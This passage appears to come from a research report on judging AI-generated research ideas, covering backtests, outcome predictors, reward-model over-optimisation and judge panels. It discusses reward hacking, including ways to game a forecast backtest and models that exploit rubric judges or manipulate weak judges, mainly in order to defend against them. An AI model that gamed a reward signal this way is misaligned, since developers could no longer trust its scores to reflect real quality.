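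The percentages are not very reliable. When Mao gave the judge papers retrieved for a different question, it still marked 20% of the questions as addressed. Two people independently labelled 90 questions and agreed on fewer than half, a score of 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two recent language models scored 0.60 with each other, so comparing only models would have made the labels look far more reliable. Comparisons between sources of questions seem more reliable than the percentages. According to all three judges that Mao tried, later work answered more of the questions based on conflicts and worded by GPT-4.1 than of those GPT-4.1 wrote alone.

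### Carrying the ideas out

In a backtest, an idea can get credit only if somebody pursued it. Testers can avoid this limit by carrying out the ideas themselves, but nobody has done so for the citation-trained generators described earlier. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested ideas from their previous study this way in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In that previous study, 79 researchers rated ideas for projects on language models without knowing whether a person or an AI system wrote them. The system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and the raters judged its ideas more novel than the human ones.

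In the second study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea. People had come up with 19 of the ideas and the AI with 24. The researchers spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers, again without knowing whether an idea came from a person or the AI.

| Rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
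|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings, and the difference was larger than chance would explain. The human ideas finished ahead, but that lead could be due to chance when each project is counted once. The study therefore shows that the first raters overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but not that the AI ideas were worse.

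When reviewers read only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed weak baselines, high costs and poor performance. Six AI proposals also called for recruiting people, such as native speakers of various languages, to judge a model's output. The researchers could not do this, so they used automatic scoring instead. Excluding those six proposals did not change the conclusions.

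Expert ratings from before and after execution were mostly weakly correlated, which is the most worrying result for anyone using such ratings as a reward. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting as papers. But all the projects concerned ways of prompting language models, and stronger models may now write better proposals. The later ratings are also expert opinions, from people who had seen the results but not what other researchers would do with them.

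### Predicting results before anyone runs the experiment

Executing an idea takes about 100 hours, which is too slow to serve as a reward, but a model that predicts the result could be used instead. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could predict which of two methods compared in the same paper had done better on most of that paper's tests. After training on 6,000 pairs, and with access to earlier papers, GPT-4.1 got 77% of 1,585 newer pairs right, compared with 52% before training. On 45 pairs about language models, it scored 64% and the majority vote of five experts scored 49%, a difference of seven pairs.

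In most papers the new method beats the old ones, so a model could do well by spotting which method was new. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was similar whether the newer or the older method had won, which counts against this explanation. Their system was right 63.6% of the time on unpublished projects from the study by Si and colleagues. They suggest using it as a reward model, but the lower score on unpublished work is probably the better guide to how it would perform.

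*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five current models could predict the effect of 288 proposed changes on scores in eight machine learning tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in results. Under simple statistical assumptions, always running the idea it ranked highest would capture √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea available. Opus 5.5 did much better on some tasks than others, and it underestimated large changes.

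These figures may overstate the models' ability. For half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would make the score worse, so that the set would be balanced. Researchers seldom try to make a score worse, and predicting whether a sincere attempt to improve it will work is probably harder.

Models predict experimental results better when they know earlier results. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), records of past experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27. When models used such predictions to choose which experiments to run, the records increased the best gain they found by 15.8%. For the TasteVal benchmark, Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the earlier results from a run and had them predict 1,173 experimental scores. The models have closed half of the gap between the accuracy of repeating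 the last score and the maximum accuracy that random variation allows.

A good predictor of scores would still reward small, quick improvements more than fruitful ideas. In TasteVal's main tests, a language model examined 540 of the AI researchers' solutions and found none with a component new to the literature. The human experts' solutions had none either. Both groups were trying to raise a fixed score within 40 hours of computing, and they could do that by recombining known methods.

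Safety research often has no such score, so testers have compared models' proposals with the experiments that researchers chose to run. In one test, they showed seven models only the main finding of each of four AI safety papers and asked them to propose the missing experiments. With up to 64 proposals per attempt, the models together recovered all eight hidden experiments from one paper but only two of seven from another. The five they missed all involved a training technique that the visible finding did not mention. Several of their other proposals were sensible but counted as misses because the researchers had not run those experiments.

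### What later papers leave out

Backtests also can't distinguish a bad idea from a good one that nobody tried. One remedy is to carry out a random sample of the unmatched ideas, as Si and colleagues did with theirs. If many of them succeed, the backtest has been penalising good ideas.

A short window also excludes ideas that succeed slowly. IdeaForecastBench allows about four months and HindSight allows 30, but some of the Sleeping Beauties that Ke and colleagues found were published decades before their citations surged. Answering a good question may also require equipment that isn't available yet. One of Mao's ten questions concerned what the James Webb Space Telescope would find on the planets of the star TRAPPIST-1, and the first relevant paper that the judge cited came out in 2024. If the telescope's launch had been delayed by five years, the question would have counted as ignored.

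Obvious next steps have the opposite problem. A forecast that someone will test a popular method on larger models is likely to come true within months, and IdeaForecastBench gives it as much credit as a surprising one. Testers could also compare each forecast with papers from just before the cutoff. If the forecast already matches several of those, a later match shows only that researchers continued existing work.

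None of these backtests covers mathematics, where forecasts could be matched to later results much more exactly. A forecaster could read Mathlib as it stood in 2024 and propose conjectures, and a prover could check whether any of them implies a theorem that people added later. The closest work is Gangloff's forecasts of which theorems curators would add to their lists, but these rank existing theorems rather than propose new ones.

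### How to game a backtest

Rewarding forecasters for matches encourages them to be vague. "Researchers will find ways to make language models reason with less compute" is likely to match something in any month. Subtracting the matches a forecast gets in an equally long period before the cutoff would remove most of this advantage, because a vague forecast gets about as many matches in both periods.

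A forecaster can also raise its score without any foresight by choosing a topic with many later papers. Suppose a forecast has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching any particular paper. The smallest set of later papers in IdeaForecastBench has 35, which gives a 3% chance of at least one match. The largest has 1,722, which gives 82%. Testers should therefore assign the topics or compare forecasts only within a topic.

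Knowledge from after the cutoff can leak in through the testers' data as well as the model's training. Mao selected highly cited papers using current citation counts, which include citations from after the cutoff, so those questions were partly shaped by later information. Asking a model whether it remembers a paper is not a reliable check for leakage. In the test on safety papers, Claude Haiku 4.5 reported recognising a paper that appeared about two months after the model's release.

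Leakage is an even bigger obstacle to training on backtests. Only papers published after a model's training cutoff can provide a reward free of leakage, so the newest models have the fewest such papers to learn from.

The surest protection is to forecast work that doesn't exist yet. Mao has published 200 questions, frozen on August 17, 2026, to be scored against papers from 2027 to 2030. No current model can have read those papers, but anybody can read the questions and decide to work on them. Mao could have kept the questions secret until 2031 by publishing only a digital fingerprint of the file, which would have been equally good proof that they hadn't changed.

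An influential model can make its own forecasts come true. Each round of IdeaForecastBench has 313 later papers on average. If one in a hundred of them were based on an idea from a model's list, about three papers would match the list and the model would appear to have foresight. Testers could estimate this effect by publishing a random half of the forecasts and comparing how often each half comes true. This comparison would still miss the influence of a popular model that suggests similar ideas to thousands of researchers in private conversations, because that would raise the scores of both halves.

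## Selection pressure and the combination of signals

A judge that does well in tests can still fail as a reward, because training produces more and more of whatever the judge overrates. The generated ideas also soon stop resembling the ones the judge was tested on.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found this gap in creative writing. They trained some judges to reason in writing before choosing the better of two stories, and others to choose immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test at every model size. But when the judges supplied the reward for training a writer, those that chose immediately produced the better writer in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by a larger reference model. The writer trained by one reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At the same stage, a writer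 whose judge had received no special training was rated 542.

The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. A follow-up with another reference model was inconclusive. Still, the citation judge of Tong and colleagues also reasons in writing, and its accuracy on pairs of real papers doesn't show how well it would work as a reward.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

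Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, anyone who selects on an imperfect signal also selects for its noise. The best-reviewed of a thousand papers is probably good, but it probably also had generous reviewers. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form to beat, because we can use statistics to work out how far to discount a high score. Discounting corrects expectations, but it doesn't change which idea ranks first if all the scores are equally noisy. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that this is ordinary error, whereas the law is about things going unexpectedly wrong.

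The extremal form, in which selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds, fits that description better. A long proof of a short statement is a sign of a main result among theorems written by people, but at the extreme ratios of proof length to statement length that a program can reach, it is more often a sign of a routine computation.

The causal form arises when someone changes the signal without changing what made it informative. Authors tend to state their most important results in the introduction, so a result's presence there is evidence of its importance, but an author who moves every lemma into the introduction doesn't make any of them more important.

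In the adversarial form, other people exploit the measure for their own ends, as researchers do when they form citation rings. One variety is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people started breeding them.

### The arithmetic of selection

Regressional error alone makes selection less effective but never harmful. Suppose that a signal and true fruitfulness are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and measure both in standard deviations from the mean. The idea with the highest signal out of n then has an expected true value of

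ρ × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. This is 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.85 for ten thousand. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected true values are therefore about 0.8, 1.3 and 1.9. The winner is only half as good as its score suggests, but a larger field still produces a better winner.

The result changes if errors are heavy-tailed, with enormous errors rare but much more common than a bell curve allows. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if errors are independent of true value and have sufficiently heavier tails, continually raising the required score eventually selects ideas no better than average. This happens because an extreme score is then most likely due to a huge error.

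To put numbers on this, suppose again that one idea in a thousand has an error large enough to beat every ordinary idea, and that these errors vary so much in size that the largest one wins regardless of the idea's true value. The winner's expected true value is then:

| Number of ideas | Normal errors only | With one huge error per thousand ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
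| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

With ten thousand ideas, choosing by the signal is no better than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that it can be worse if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, because signal and goal are then negatively correlated among the top scorers.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models and found that their scores mostly resembled a bell curve. That is reassuring about those models, but the favourable theorem also requires errors to be independent of quality, and in practice they probably are not. Some signals in earlier sections, such as raw citation counts and the "taste" score for Mathlib items, obviously have heavy tails. Capping such a score removes the incentive to inflate it past the cap, but a false score at the cap still ties with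 the best honest ones.

### Over-optimisation of reward models

The classic experiments are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. As Gao and colleagues optimised answers against a small model, the large model's score first rose and then fell. When they simply picked the best of n answers, it followed

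R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the original model would write. It is 1.9 for the best of 100 answers and 2.9 for the best of 10,000. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

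In the jointly normal case above, the gain is almost exactly proportional to d, so regressional error can lower α but cannot make the curve turn down. Gao and colleagues therefore attributed the fall mostly to the extremal form. They did not expect to see the adversarial form because their models were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, which may not be true of current models.

How much optimisation a reward model can bear depends on its data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain that grows roughly as

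√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the amount of optimisation, which equals d² in the formula above. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain followed the predicted dependence on M closely, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Data helps slowly. Over that 500-fold range, √(ln M) rises by only 40%.

Their exact limit implies that, with the 92 comparisons in TASTE, the ceiling stops rising beyond about 500 candidates, and a generator can easily produce that many ideas in an hour. The theory assumes that the reward model has no information except the comparisons, so a language model trained on the literature might do better.

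Labeling the generator's latest output slows the decline. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β × d × ln k to the final score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from four to eight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also notes these diminishing returns.

More recent experiments use an LLM judge with a list of criteria, as a developer might well do to score research proposals. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to answer medical questions using rewards from a weaker judge, while a stronger judge checked its progress. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after 240 steps and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from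 its peak. Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step reduced that fall to about 16 points and kept the answers more varied.

A better judge helps only with errors in applying the criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared a weak and a strong judge, using three leading models as a reference panel. Under the weak judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

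Yet even when the strong judge was used for training, models asked to judge overall quality without the list preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. Similarly, a research proposal could satisfy every item about novelty, feasibility and clarity without containing a fruitful idea.

### What averaging several signals buys

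If every signal has errors, averaging several should cancel some of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the standard formula for J signals whose errors each have variance σ² and correlate with one another at r:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + r × (J − 1)/J)

If true fruitfulness has a variance of 1 and each signal's error has a variance of 3, one signal has a correlation of 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.50 with fruitfulness. Averaging three signals with independent errors cuts the error variance from 3 to 1 and raises the correlation to 1/√2, or 0.71. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging cuts the error variance only to 2, and the correlation with fruitfulness is 0.58.

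| Signals averaged | Correlation between errors | Correlation with fruitfulness | Expected value of the best of 100 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.63 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.77 |

Two signals with unrelated errors are thus as good as a hundred whose errors correlate at 0.5.

Language models on a panel can make many of the same errors, so adding models may add little information. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have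 produced fewer than one such case. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes barely helped.

This may get worse as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Judges also favour answers from models in their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points in *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026). A panel should therefore at least exclude models from the generator's family.

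Popularity is the most likely source of error shared by the signals in this report. A fashionable topic attracts more citations and mentions, and it leads to more later papers that a backtest can match. Experts may also rate it highly because they hear about it often. A judge trained on citations learns the same bias, and an LLM judge without this training has already absorbed it from the literature. Averaging these signals might therefore mostly produce a more precise measure of popularity.

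Current fashion has much less effect on how much a lemma shortens a fixed set of human proofs, though people chose which proofs to write. It also has less effect on the result of an experiment. Both signals have other faults, such as ignoring questions that nobody has asked yet, but these faults are unrelated to fashion, so averaging these signals with ones that follow fashion can reduce the error. Gangloff's results fit this, since an LLM judge's score combined with features of a theorem and its proof was a better predictor of which theorems people single out than either was alone.

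A single huge error can also distort an average. If each of three signals has such an error on one idea in a thousand, about 30 ideas in 10,000 will have an absurdly high average. The median will be absurdly high only if at least two signals have such errors on the same idea, which happens about three times in a million if the errors are independent. However, the median also ignores a correct, outstanding score if only one signal gives it, and it doesn't protect against something that misleadingly raises all three scores, such as an invented result.

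Training pushes a model toward answers that exploit such shared weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the scores of several models as the reward for solving school mathematics problems. Progress was smoother than with one judge, but eventually the panel's score still rose while the share of correct answers fell. Afrin and Shihab proved that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share, because in the scores it looks the same as real quality. Detecting it requires information from outside the panel.

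### Designs and what they cost

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, considers some distortion unavoidable with any metric. The realistic aim is to make the metric hard to game and to notice gaming early.

| Design | Main cost | Attack it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one signal out of training | An extra, usually dearer, signal | Tricks that fool only the training signal | Errors that both signals share |
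| Accept definitions provisionally | A cluttered library and a long wait | Definitions that look elegant but do no work | Definitions that the program's own theorems use |
| Delay the reward | Years without feedback | Fads and short bursts of citations | Patient citation rings |
| Audit random ideas | Expert time | Common tricks, including unforeseen ones | Rare tricks and experts' shared beliefs |
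| Reserve effort for low-ranked ideas | Some weaker projects | Blind spots that would otherwise confirm themselves | Ideas that the generator never proposes |

Yang and colleagues, for example, kept their stronger judge out of training. It cost 20 times as much as the training judge, so they used it only every 20 steps. A developer can stop training when the two judges' scores diverge. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to stop early. Under the paper's conditions, the right amount of optimisation towards a flawed objective yields valuable outcomes, but extreme optimisation yields catastrophic ones. However, a developer who checks the held-out signal after every change and keeps the changes that raise it has started training on that signal.

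Provisional acceptance suits definitions because, in Gangloff's study, later use identified the important ones better than anything visible in advance. A library could put new definitions in a separate area, where they would not hinder automated provers, and after, say, three years, keep those that have shortened other people's proofs.

A delayed reward can't train a generator directly, but developers can use it to correct the judge that trains the generator. The judge would score ideas immediately, and each year the developers would retrain it on the outcomes of ideas it had scored five years earlier. These outcomes would be fresh labels in Gao and colleagues' sense, though with a five-year delay.

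Random audits are practical if experts only have to read the ideas. At ten minutes each, auditing 100 of 10,000 ideas takes about 17 hours. If 5% of the ideas use some trick, the audit will almost certainly include at least one of them. If only 0.1% do, the chance is about 10%, yet those ten ideas may occupy the top ten places. Some of the audits should therefore go to the highest scorers. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier work in which labels for cases where the judges disagreed were no more useful than labels for random cases. Selecting cases by disagreement also misses errors that all the judges share.

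The last design addresses good ideas that a signal wrongly rejects. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), when a judge tends to wrongly reject a certain kind of answer, a model trained on its verdicts turns that tendency into a rule, and using a panel of judges does not remove the tendency. If a funder never supports such ideas, no evidence will show that the judge was wrong.

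A reserve modestly lowers the average value of the ideas funded. If the signal's correlation with true value is 0.5, a funder who supports the highest-scoring idea in every hundred gets an average true value of 1.25. Giving a tenth of the places to random ideas from the lower half of the scores reduces this to about 1.09. In return, the funder has a chance of finding some of the truly best 1% of ideas, about 6% of which would score in the lower half.

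### When AI systems write, review and cite

All these designs need some information that the AI systems being trained did not produce, and such information is becoming harder to find. An AI system can now write a paper, a second can review it, and others can cite it. If developers then train a judge on those citations and use that judge to train the next generator, any preference the systems share will look like evidence of fruitfulness.

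*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reviews how much of this already happens. AI-written material is entering the scientific record, and later AI systems reuse papers and reviews, but nobody has yet demonstrated the complete loop.

The evidence about the separate steps is better. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that papers rewritten to suit an AI reviewer became 6.5% more similar to one another. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) studied models choosing references from papers shown to them at random, so every paper had the same chance of being seen. Citations still became concentrated on a few papers, so showing the models a wider selection would not solve the problem. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises experiments in which help from a language model made individual stories more creative but the stories as a group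 less diverse, a loss that a reader rating them one at a time would have missed.

Even a small shared preference can compound over rounds of training. Suppose 10% of papers are on a topic that is no more fruitful than others, and each round multiplies the odds of a paper being on that topic by 1.2. If AI systems write all the papers, the topic's share rises to 41% after ten rounds and 81% after twenty.

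Now suppose that people write half of the papers and still devote 10% of theirs to the topic. The generator learns from the mixture, and the topic's overall share settles at about 12%. People's independent choices almost cancel the drift, but this protection disappears if they follow the fashion too or choose their topics by asking the same models. Recording which papers, reviews and citations came from AI systems would therefore help a judge's developers check its preferences against work that people chose for themselves.
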